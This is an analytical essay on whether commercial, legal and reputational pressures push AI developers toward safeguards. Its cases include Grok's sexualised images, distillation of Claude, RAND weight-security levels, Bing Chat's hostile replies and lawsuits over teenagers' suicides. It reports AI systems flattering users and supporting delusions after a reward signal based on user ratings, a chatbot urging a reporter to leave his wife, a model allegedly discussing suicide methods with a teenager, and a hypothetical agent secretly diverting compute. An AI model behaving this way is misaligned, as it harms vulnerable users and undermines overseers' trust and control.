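Apple was also under pressure, with legal reasons both to be strict and to avoid looking vindictive. The senators warned that inaction would undermine its claims "in public and in court" that its store offers a safer experience than downloading apps directly. *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, contrasts the stores' inaction on Grok with how quickly, after government pressure, they had removed apps for reporting immigration enforcement. According to Leeman, in *Apple Threatened to Drop Elon Musk’s Grok From App Store*, X and xAI were suing Apple and accused it of unfairly dragging out Grok's reviews, which Apple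 denies.

xAI's safety framework, by contrast, probably had little to do with the fix. In August 2025 the framework of xAI (2025) covered two categories of risk, malicious use and loss of control. The version of 30 December, which xAI updated one day before the flood of images began, kept those categories. It sets a precise limit for biology and chemistry, where xAI's models must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on an internal test, but it doesn't mention sexual images. At most, someone could stretch its general policy of declining requests that show clear criminal intent and risk severe harm to others.

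After the scandal, xAI published a new version of its framework in June 2026. Its four main areas of risk are weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. It still doesn't mention sexual images, which suggests that xAI didn't come to see the scandal as a failure of its framework.

### How well the fix held

After X announced its new limits, nine Reuters journalists asked Grok to sexualise photographs, often telling it that the person pictured had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts (82%) in the first round and 29 of 43 (67%) in the second, according to the security company Malwarebytes. Reuters published *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) on 3 February, four days after Apple had described Grok to the senators as substantially improved. Some of the tests may have come before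 Apple's approval, so they can't show exactly how good the approved version was.

In April NBC News found that far fewer of these images were appearing on X. Grok could still make similar ones, and some users had reworded their prompts, MacRumors reports. The fix seems to have done more to reduce the number of images in public view than to stop people willing to work around it. That might be enough to satisfy a gatekeeper that acts on complaints and news coverage.

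Reuters also tried its prompts on systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta, which refused them. These companies' frameworks focus on extreme harms, so brand protection, customers and the law are more likely explanations for the refusals. But the same motives had not been enough at xAI. Virginia's attorney general, who sued over the images in November 2026, alleges that xAI removed industry-standard safeguards to attract users to a lagging product. The lawsuit quotes xAI's promise that Grok would answer "spicy questions" that most other AI systems reject. The company says it promptly tightened protections when people misused the tool. If Virginia is right, a commercial motive made Grok less safe until outsiders intervened.

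App stores have also had trouble with smaller developers. In October 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a research group, used test accounts for 13-year-olds and found 135 apps across Apple's and Google's stores that offered to make sexual images of people without their consent. MacDailyNews' *Apple responds to U.S. senators over 'nudify' apps on the App Store* (2026) reports that Apple said it had removed 28 of the apps before it received the findings and then acted against the others that broke its rules.

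Some developers get an app through review and add the forbidden feature in a later update. *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2026), from Senator Ron Wyden's office, reports that the nudify apps researchers had found through advertisements on Meta's platforms made over $100 million in revenue. Apple and Google take a share of many in-app purchases, so a ban can cost them money. Apple has since tightened its guidelines to name these apps explicitly, though, as Sherman objects, its existing rules already prohibited them.

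### What buyers and gatekeepers leave out

Anyone can recognise a racist insult or a fake nude photograph, but a request for help with a weapon can be much harder to spot. An experienced microbiologist who wanted to make a virus more dangerous would ask a series of laboratory questions, many of which a vaccine researcher might also ask, and spend weeks rewording the ones that the model refused. A general filter for violence would not flag a question about growing a virus in animal cells.

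Developers need specialist knowledge to build a filter that can stop someone from making a biological weapon. xAI worked with outside organisations, including the biosecurity group SecureBio, to identify the steps its filters should block. Its December 2025 framework lists them, and they include growing pathogens in animal cell cultures and measuring infectious doses. Both are routine work at a vaccine company, which would see a filter on those subjects as a defect in the product. Customer demand can therefore push against this kind of safeguard. It gives developers much less reason to build filters like Anthropic's ASL-3 classifiers, which target help with chemical and biological weapons, than to build the ones customers require.

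The general rules offer some protection. A crude request for help with killing people would probably trigger a cloud platform's violence filter, and an app that openly offered such help would probably fail Apple's review. But the app store and the bank have little reason to hire biologists to spend weeks trying to get past the filter. They would also be unlikely to hear about it if an expert succeeded, because the expert wouldn't complain.

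Customers, cloud platforms and app stores also don't set requirements for models that nobody can buy yet. The OpenAI model that breached Hugging Face in July 2026 was unreleased, so it had no customers and was not subject to app review. A customer may ask how a finished product behaves, but has little reason to ask the developer to test for dangerous abilities during training or to stop training if the tests find them. In many safety frameworks, developers promise to do both.

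### Whether corporate demand also reduces catastrophic risk

Some people who think about AI safety expect more from corporate buyers, because everyday reliability and protection against catastrophe can overlap. For example, an AI agent might secretly divert a customer's computing power to run unauthorised tasks. The customer would object because it pays for that computing power and the agent's work gets worse, but the same behaviour might also be an early sign of a model that escapes human control. A developer that can show its agents don't do this gains a selling point and may also lower the larger risk. Business leaders also have a selfish reason to avoid a disaster that would wreck the economy they sell into.

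Sceptics accept the overlap but doubt that customers will pay for anything beyond it. They compare a supplier that advertises a lower risk of extinction to one that promises part of its revenue to climate charities, because in both cases everyone benefits, whether or not they buy. They also point out that a developer can reduce catastrophic risk by giving its safety research to competitors for free. A customer who cared about humanity's safety would value that, but it is hard to imagine a bank choosing its chatbot supplier for this reason. A developer may even prefer to keep a discovery secret if it makes its product more reliable than its rivals'.

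How far commercial motives help prevent catastrophes depends largely on whether the failures customers notice have the same causes as potentially catastrophic ones. For loss of control, they plausibly do, because companies and people worried about losing control of AI both want agents that follow instructions and stay within their permissions. But customers mostly learn from failures that happen often. An agent could behave well on millions of ordinary tasks and still do something terrible in a rare situation that no customer had tested. If its good record led companies to give it access to more systems, it could do more damage.

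The overlap is smaller for misuse, because a customer usually wants a model that does what its user asks, and some users seek help with weapons. Research on attacks is a partial exception. A bank wants to stop criminals from hijacking its chatbot with hidden instructions, and better defences against this may also help against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its safeguards. xAI plans in its framework to strengthen its models against both. But a bank can stop paying for better defences once fraud is rare enough that it costs little, while a filter against help with pandemic weapons may need to stop almost every attempt.

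## Protecting model weights as trade secrets

Customers' security questions are mostly about their own data, but a developer has its own reasons to guard its model weights. The American research organisation RAND (2024) cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief would avoid that cost and pay only to run the model, which RAND puts at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

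RAND's researchers write that there has always been a commercial motive to secure AI models, and that worries about national security have added a second one. (Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. They give up this advantage, and nobody needs to steal from them.)

### What trade-secret law asks of the owner

American law gives developers another reason to guard their weights. Under the U.S. Code (2021), information is a trade secret only if its owner "has taken reasonable measures to keep such information secret" and the information has economic value because other people don't know it. The definition covers formulas, designs and computer code in any form, so secret weights very probably qualify. A developer that left its weights on an unprotected server could lose its legal claim against a rival who copied them.

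However, the measures only have to be reasonable, and the case of Linwei Ding suggests that this standard is not very demanding. Google hired Ding as a software engineer in 2019. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's original indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), he began copying confidential files in May 2022. He pasted their contents into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Over the next year he took more than 500 files this way. Meanwhile, a Chinese start-up offered him a job as chief technology officer, and he later founded his own company in Shanghai.

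Prosecutors had to show that Google had tried to keep the files secret. They listed its guards, cameras, two-factor logins, confidentiality agreements and a system that logged certain data transfers, and said it had restricted the stolen secrets to employees whose work involved them. Yet Google noticed nothing until December 2023, when it detected a later batch of uploads. About 19 months after Ding started copying, Google learned that he had pitched his company to investors in Beijing, and only then did it find the earlier uploads.

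Ding's lawyers argued that Google's measures weren't reasonable because more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The jury still convicted him in January 2026 of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August the judge upheld the theft counts but threw out the espionage counts, because prosecutors hadn't proved that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government.

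In September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing and that the State Department has sanctioned his business network.

A company can satisfy trade-secret law with security that one employee evaded for a year and a half using a notes app. The law therefore gives developers a reason to have ordinary corporate security, but little reason to go beyond it. It is also of little use against thieves beyond the reach of American courts.

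The case also helps show how Google would protect its secrets without a safety framework. Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024, two months after the indictment, so the framework can't explain the measures Google had in place while Ding was copying. Ding didn't take any weights. The secrets in the indictment were designs for AI chips and for the software that makes thousands of them work together, which a competitor could use to train many models of its own.

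### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also get much of a model's ability without obtaining its weights, through distillation. This means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Developers routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, but distillation by a competitor is a commercial threat.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of sending Claude more than 16 million requests through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By October Anthropic was accusing seven developers. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators linked to Alibaba. The operators allegedly added a fixed instruction to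 each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering, and used the results to train Alibaba's Qwen models.

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names six Chinese companies and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. Outsiders can't check most of the figures, because they come from the companies' private records. But distillation itself is no secret. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents and other documents and found that it had spread from research into mainstream industrial use, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

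The law is less useful against distillation than it was against Ding. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, and Chinese officials defend it as a standard technique. A developer can complain that a rival broke its terms of service, but the rival got the answers by querying the model, and American trade-secret law generally lets people study a product they obtained lawfully. Developers therefore rely mostly on technical defences.

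Anthropic says it has cut the extraction of Claude's reasoning on its platform by a factor of 10 to 100. According to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*, it did this by using a classifier to detect attempts, preventing new accounts from editing Claude's earlier context, and banning offenders, sometimes within two hours. The company says it has lost significant revenue and trillions of tokens of paid traffic as a result. The measures also block some legitimate requests, fewer than one in a thousand.

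A developer can have commercial reasons to turn down sales. If a customer would pay $1 million for answers and use them to build a product that takes $10 million of business from the developer, a profit-seeking developer will refuse the sale.

Anthropic also gives a safety reason, arguing that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so dangerous abilities can spread without them. That may well be true, in which case these defences may also protect the public. The company says that Zhipu, another of the seven, tried to copy the cyber skills of Claude Fable 5, found the model's defences too strong, and switched to an older Claude model and one from another developer. After Anthropic tightened its security, DeepSeek and Moonshot reportedly turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, though IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* stresses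 that nobody has published evidence for this.

When a distiller moves on to a competitor's model, the first developer has solved its commercial problem, but the public gains much less because the same dangerous skill can spread from the second model.

### A mixed motive stated openly

The reasoning text that distillers want is also useful for safety. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Users saw only a summary of that reasoning. OpenAI explained that the raw text could one day help it monitor a model, for example for signs that the model was trying to manipulate the user. For that to work, OpenAI couldn't train the model to make its reasoning presentable, and it didn't want to show users the unpolished text. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage.

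This was unusually frank. It still doesn't reveal how much each reason mattered, and competitive advantage alone would probably have been enough. Two years later OpenAI said it had disrupted a campaign to extract this hidden reasoning, involving more than 15,000 users, and attributed its core to people linked to Moonshot. (Moonshot has previously denied building its models through distillation.)

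The two motives would lead a developer to respond differently if outside safety researchers asked to read the raw text. A developer that hid it only to keep it useful for monitoring would have little reason to refuse, while one worried about competitors would want to limit how many people saw it. Hiding the text also reduces safety in one way, since users lose a way to check how the model reached its answer.

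### Five levels of security

RAND's study is the most detailed public account of what it would take to protect weights. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies and government specialists, and identified 38 ways to steal weights. They defined five security levels according to which attackers each should stop. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

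| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets at random | Multifactor login, access controls, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make opportunistic attacks with moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes them hard to copy, an insider-threat program |
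| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the world's most capable states | Storage with no connection to outside networks, eight independent layers of security |

The experts mostly agreed about the first two levels and disagreed more about each higher one. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some wanted to cut the number of employees with access to the weights to a few dozen at most, which others considered unnecessary or impractical. RAND concluded that nobody could achieve SL5 in 2024, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

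### Where commercial interest runs out

The most direct estimate comes from *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a February 2024 talk by Jeffrey Ladish, who used to work on security at Anthropic and now runs the nonprofit Palisade Research. He argued that existing incentives might get companies to SL3, and some of them to SL4, but thought it very unlikely that they would get any company to SL5. He guessed that most leading developers were then between SL2 and SL3.

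His reason was cost. He guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget, and he cited a RAND estimate that the necessary research might take five years. A company that paid for this while its rivals didn't would fall behind.

Ladish presented these numbers as guesses, and they are now old. Anthropic's revenue has since grown into the billions, so it has far more to lose. In the Gordon-Loeb model, a firm with four times as much at stake accepts half the risk. Commercial interest may therefore motivate more security spending today than it did in early 2024, although attackers also have more to gain.

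RAND's later work on a related problem suggests that costs still rise sharply after SL3. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) apply the five levels to the techniques and know-how behind AI models. They describe the first two levels as ordinary good practice that most frontier developers may already follow, and think a company could probably reach the third and still look like a normal company. The fourth and fifth could mean shielded rooms, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel. They don't estimate how many of these measures companies would choose to adopt, but few companies seem likely to accept shielded rooms and travel restrictions to protect profits alone.

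### Why firms underinvest

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, written soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025, former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that security burdens developers more by slowing them down than by costing them money. He says some employees will find it harder to contribute if fewer of them can access the weights. If a company divides its research into compartments, fewer people see each problem, and progress may slow.

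He estimates that no company in the main race is more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. A measure that slowed research by half, or annoyed researchers so much that they left for a rival, would therefore be untenable. Most measures are far less disruptive, but adopting them all at once would still disrupt work severely, so companies add a few at a time and do as much as they think they can without falling too far behind. Brundage didn't expect this to stop the most capable states from stealing very powerful systems.

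A serious breach would also slow a company down, but it might happen years later, and people tend to plan badly for the distant future. The public might never find out, and then the company's reputation wouldn't suffer even if its users or national security did.

If a rival uses stolen weights to train a better product, the developer loses sales even if no one hears about the theft. But the developer may lose nothing if a spy agency quietly uses the same weights for hacking, so commercial interest does least to prevent that kind of theft.

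Brundage still thinks that developers can protect weights, and that weights are the best thing to protect. A frontier model takes up terabytes, almost nobody needs to handle the file directly, and a data centre can limit how fast data leaves it. An algorithmic idea, however, can fit in a sentence or two, which an employee can remember and repeat at a new job. He wants governments and companies to share the cost of developing better security, since a single company would get only part of the benefit.

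### What each motive predicts

A developer that cares only about its trade secrets will protect whatever a competitor could use, including training methods, data, chip designs and product plans as well as weights. It will worry about departing employees and industrial spies, and work hard to stop distillation. It will care less about protecting a model once a better one replaces it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, matching a model that cost $78 million to train would cost about $10 million two years later. A thief would save much less by stealing the old weights, so the developer would have much less reason to guard them.

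A safety framework gives developers different priorities. Protecting the weights comes first, because the developer's filters don't restrict how a thief uses a stolen copy. The most worrying thieves are those who would misuse the model, such as terrorist groups, even if they would never compete with the developer. The weights also need protection for as long as the model is dangerous, even if nobody would pay to use it anymore.

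This last difference has a limit. If other developers have published equally dangerous models, guarding the old one no longer protects the public much either. But a model could easily lose its commercial value before that happens, so whether a developer keeps strict security on its retired models would be a good test of its motives.

The predictions largely overlap at SL3. RAND put industrial spies and terrorists at the same level because stopping them takes a similar amount of investment, and many of the measures are the same. A developer that reaches SL3 may be protecting its profits, the public or both. A measure is better evidence of a framework's effect if it protects weights much more than other secrets.

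### Anthropic's limits on outgoing data

When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 security in May 2025, it announced limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, which it calls egress bandwidth controls. These limits take advantage of the weights' large file size. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, a thief could copy it in less than half an hour. At 10 megabits per second, the same theft would take more than 18 days, giving the security team much more time to notice. The lower limit would barely slow answers to customers, since a thousand-word answer would still leave in a few thousandths of a second.

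The same limit would protect almost no other trade secrets. Five hundred one-megabyte PDFs, about as many files as Ding uploaded in his first year of copying, could be uploaded in under seven minutes. A developer worried mainly about industrial espionage would therefore have less reason to build these limits than one worried specifically about its weights.

This doesn't prove that the framework was responsible, because the weights are also valuable property. The RAND experts also disagreed heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and expected them to barely affect legitimate work, while others expected them to be ineffective and to severely harm it. If the first group is right, the limits would disrupt so little work that a company might well adopt them to protect its investment.

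### Which insiders the standard covered

The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy listed employees among the people who shouldn't be able to steal the weights under ASL-3. About a week before activating the standard, Anthropic changed the policy to exclude sophisticated insiders, roughly those employees who already had lasting access to systems that process the weights or could request more access. RAND's SL3, by contrast, is meant to stop insiders.

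Ding stole files that his job allowed him to open. The revised standard probably wouldn't cover an employee with the same kind of access to Anthropic's weights, even though a company protecting trade secrets has a strong commercial reason to guard against employees leaving for a competitor. Anthropic may have guarded against them anyway, but its framework no longer required it to.

Critics could reasonably conclude that Anthropic weakened its standard because it was about to miss it, which would mean the framework failed to make the company do the hardest part of the work. But a company that felt free to ignore its policy wouldn't have needed to amend it, so the written standard evidently had some influence inside Anthropic.

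### Karnofsky's mixed verdict

Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and later led the work on the February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy. That month he published an account of how the earlier versions worked in practice. He thinks the framework caused a concerted effort across the company to reach ASL-3 security. In his view, Anthropic built up its capacity for security work faster, focused more on protecting weights, and certainly worked more on the outbound data limits than it otherwise would have.

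He considers only the first of these effects clearly good. He thinks the data limits were a reasonable bet, though others could disagree. He isn't sure weights were the best priority, partly because they are so hard to protect against the strongest attackers. He also worries that Anthropic neglected many small, unglamorous improvements that would have helped against a wide range of threats.

If he is right, the framework changed what Anthropic's security team worked on as well as how much it could do. Some of the work on weights may have displaced work on general security, which also protects customers' data and trade secrets. Counting only the new protections for weights would then overestimate the framework's benefit.

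Karnofsky also describes confusion within Anthropic about what ASL-3 required. Some people thought it required that even technically skilled employees with authorised access be unable to steal the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard didn't cover sophisticated insiders, which is what the amended text says. He thinks the company probably meets this lower standard even without the data limits.

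So the framework may have prompted the limits even though Anthropic didn't need them to comply with it. A public goal can lead staff to start projects that its final wording turns out not to require.

Karnofsky has a stake in the question, since he works for Anthropic, promoted these policies from the start and was defending a controversial revision when he wrote this. He also believes frameworks can push companies to do more, which gives him a reason to see such an effect. But defending the revision gave him a reason to stress the old version's flaws too, and he saw decisions that outsiders couldn't. He judges the security work less favourably than the filters against chemical and biological misuse, which suggests that he wasn't crediting the framework with everything.

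The framework did less to get Anthropic beyond ASL-3. Staff generally understood the next levels to require protection against state-backed attackers, and the company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would need such protection within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide it in that time without pausing AI development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. He didn't think Anthropic should do either while its competitors carried on. The February 2026 version turned such requirements into recommendations for the whole industry and no longer presented them as a plan Anthropic would follow alone.

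## Safeguards added after public failures and lawsuits

A developer can't hide a public chatbot's hostile replies to users the way it can sometimes hide a theft of its model weights. In February 2023 Microsoft let the public try a new version of its Bing search engine, with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. Prakash (2023) reported in *Fortune* that within about a week, journalists were describing replies that sounded angry, fearful and confused. After one user revealed they were a journalist, the chatbot wrote that it felt "betrayed and angry". On 16 February *The New York Times* published a conversation in which the chatbot said it loved the reporter and urged him to leave his wife.

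The next day, Microsoft capped Bing Chat at five exchanges per conversation and 50 per day, according to TweakTown's *Microsoft slaps limitations on Bing Chat after AI produces concerning answers*. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* explained that very long sessions could confuse the model. It added that most people found their answers within five exchanges, so the cap did little harm to the company's business.

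The same chain of events has since led to many other fixes. Someone posts a bad answer with the product's name visible, the press repeats it, and the developer makes a change because it fears losing users or market value. This doesn't happen when nobody can trace the harm to a company. The victim of a fraudulent email, for instance, seldom learns whether a model wrote it, let alone which one.

### Six failures and their fixes

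The table shows the number of days from wide publicity, or from the filing of a lawsuit, to the first fix that users could notice. For the GPT-4o update, the count starts at the full release.

| Failure | Starting date | First fix | Days | Did the developer's framework cover the harm? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bing's hostile replies | 16 February 2023 | Limits on chat length | 1 | No framework existed |
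| Gemini's inaccurate images of people | 21 February 2024 | Pause on images of people | 1 | Google had no framework yet |
| Character.AI: suicide of a 14-year-old user | 22 October 2024 | Pop-ups with a crisis line, changes for minors | 0–1 | No framework |
| GPT-4o's flattery | 25 April 2025 | New instructions to the model, then withdrawal | 2 | No |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | 8 July 2025 | Deletion of posts, new filter on hate speech | 0 | No (draft framework) |
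| ChatGPT: suicide of a 16-year-old user | 26 August 2025 | Parental controls | 34 | No |

Safety frameworks can't explain these fixes, because no framework covered the harms involved. But the table includes only famous failures that led to a response, so it can't show how often developers ignore a failure or fix one before the public notices.

Google's response to complaints about its Gemini chatbot shows how much a developer may think it has to lose. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reports that on 21 February 2024 users began posting Gemini's pictures of America's Founding Fathers as people of colour, and that Google paused the feature the next morning. Gemini had also drawn racially diverse soldiers in Hitler's army and refused requests for pictures of white people. In a leaked letter quoted in *Sundar Pichai blasts Google staff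 for offending customers with Gemini AI bias* (Hetzner, 2024), Google's chief executive told staff that people trust the company's products because they are accurate and unbiased.

Fox Business' *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout* reported that Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $96.9 billion in market value after the pause. The loss came too late to have caused the pause, and share prices move for many reasons. Still, it was large enough to alarm executives at other developers and stay in their minds.

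Grok's posts caused less commercial damage. In July 2025 the chatbot praised Hitler on X, a few days after xAI instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI deleted posts the same day, removed the instruction and later apologised, blaming a software update that had been live for 16 hours. The company released its next model the day after the posts spread, and within a week the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million.

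### An update that users liked

A developer can release a harmful product because customers like it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened with an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Sycophancy here means telling people what they want to hear, which includes validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive decisions.

OpenAI trains a model by scoring its answers with several reward signals and adjusting it to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

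The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI released the update anyway, completing the rollout on Friday 25 April. Users soon reported that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea and even supporting delusions, as VentureBeat (2025) describes. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began withdrawing the update on Monday.

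According to OpenAI, a separate check covers the severe harms in its Preparedness Framework, such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. That check did not cover sycophancy, but OpenAI still withdrew the sycophantic update within days. It also promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block future releases, though no framework required it to.

Publicity can also make a developer bring back a product some people consider unsafe. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, many users complained that they missed the older model's warmth, and within days the company restored it for paying customers.

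### Lawsuits over teenagers' deaths

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. His mother sued the company that October. Character.AI announced safeguards at about the same time, including pop-ups directing users who mentioned self-harm to a crisis line. After further lawsuits, it announced a separate model for teenagers and tools for parents. In October 2025 it said it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats, citing news reports and questions from regulators. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle several families' lawsuits.

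In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI over his suicide that April. They allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him more than 200 times, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. On the day of the lawsuit it acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It announced parental controls a week later and introduced them on 29 September.

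By March 2026 OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths, and it listed them among its main business risks in a document for investors. That summer it introduced ChatGPT for Teens. Tangermann (2026) judged from early impressions that the product was unlikely to help much, in *ChatGPT for Teens Is an Immediate, Dismal Failure*. In October the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media reported that safeguards OpenAI had promised for the product weren't working as described, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*.

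A developer can improve its reputation just by announcing a safeguard, at least until someone tests it, but parents need the safeguard to work.

### Signs of a reputational motive

Three patterns suggest that a developer added a safeguard to protect its reputation:

- It follows publicity about the harm, even though the developer had earlier warnings.
- It covers what the publicity covered and little else.
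- The developer may loosen it when attention fades.

Under a safety framework, a developer should add a safeguard when a test shows that a model is dangerous, whether or not the press has noticed, and keep it for as long as the danger lasts.

Timing is the weakest of these signs, because developers also learn from publicity about problems they didn't know they had. Microsoft might have shortened Bing's conversations just as quickly if it had received the same complaints privately. The GPT-4o case is better evidence, since some testers had noticed a problem before the release. But their doubts were vague, and the users' complaints gave clear examples of what was wrong.

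Developers also get so much bad press that almost any new safeguard will follow some of it. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a tool for detecting abuse material and support for investigators on 16 November 2026, less than six weeks after the critical report on ChatGPT for Teens. The announcement and the report may be unrelated despite the timing, because the company was building on earlier work against child abuse and the report was about its product for teenagers.

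It therefore helps to compare each fix with the complaints that prompted it. Google paused only the generation of images of people, which had caused its embarrassment. xAI's repairs after July 2025 dealt with hate speech, and six months later the company faced the scandal over undressed images of women and children. OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o update went further and included faults unrelated to the complaints.

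Microsoft also loosened its cap on Bing Chat. Four days after introducing the cap, it raised the limits to six exchanges per conversation and 60 a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back*. By 1 June the limits had reached 30 per conversation and 300 a day, according to Okemwa (2023), in *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*.

However, Microsoft had said from the start that it would consider raising the limits, so it may have loosened them because it had improved the chatbot or because it had always meant the cap to be temporary. Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024) reports that Google began restoring Gemini's images of people about six months after the pause. Google's *New in Gemini* describes technical improvements and announces early access for paying users. A developer can reasonably remove a temporary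 restriction once it has repaired the fault, so loosening is better evidence of a reputational motive if the fault remains.

### OpenAI's plans for adult content

OpenAI's plan to allow erotica in ChatGPT is a harder test, because the company announced a date for loosening a restriction and then didn't loosen it. In October 2025, seven weeks after the Raine lawsuit, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT quite restrictive out of concern for users' mental health. He said the company now had better tools and could relax most of those limits, and that from December it would also allow erotica for verified adults. After critics objected, he replied that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

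OpenAI moved the launch of adult mode from December to early 2026 after Altman told staff to concentrate on the main ChatGPT product, according to Shrivastava in *OpenAI reportedly delays release of 'Adult mode' in ChatGPT again*. In January the company introduced software worldwide that estimates whether a user is under 18. It delayed adult mode again in early March and shelved it indefinitely later that month. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that adult mode still had no launch date.

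The timing of OpenAI's decisions doesn't fit the idea that developers simply loosen restrictions as attention fades. OpenAI announced looser restrictions while the lawsuit was still in the news, then dropped the plan months later, after a scandal at another company over Grok's sexual images. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) reports that the images had alarmed OpenAI's investors.

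Some investors also asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside", The Next Web reports, citing the *Financial Times*. Their objection was commercial, but other objections concerned users' welfare or the technology. Advisers feared that people would form unhealthy attachments to the chatbot. Engineers found that models trained on sexual material also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which were hard to filter out. The age estimates were wrong about 10% of the time.

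OpenAI was also turning towards business customers, and it closed its video app Sora the same week. The episode therefore only partly supports the loosening pattern. OpenAI planned to relax its limits once it thought it could do so safely, and fear of a scandal helped stop it. But the episode shows no sign that a restriction disappears just because people stop talking about it.

### What a lawsuit adds

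A developer can wait out bad press, but it has to respond to a lawsuit. Even if it wins, it has to pay lawyers and may have to hand over internal messages showing what its staff knew, which can lead to more bad press. The risk of being sued therefore increases what a developer stands to lose from an accident, which makes it worth spending more on safety.

How much that loss rises depends on the courts. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims by Setzer's mother to go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat a chatbot's answers as protected speech. If the judge had ruled the other way, developers would have had much less to fear from similar cases.

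Liability can also make a developer consider harm to people who don't use its product, whom its customers have little reason to protect. In December 2025 the estate of an 83-year-old Connecticut woman sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had fed her son's delusions before he killed her. She was not the one using ChatGPT. If her estate wins, developers will have a financial reason to consider people who never agreed to their terms of service.

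A developer may be judgment-proof, meaning that it lacks the assets to pay for the harm it may cause. Victims also have to identify the developer and prove that its model contributed to the harm, which would be difficult if a terrorist had combined several models with textbooks and laboratory experience.

### What insurers exclude and require

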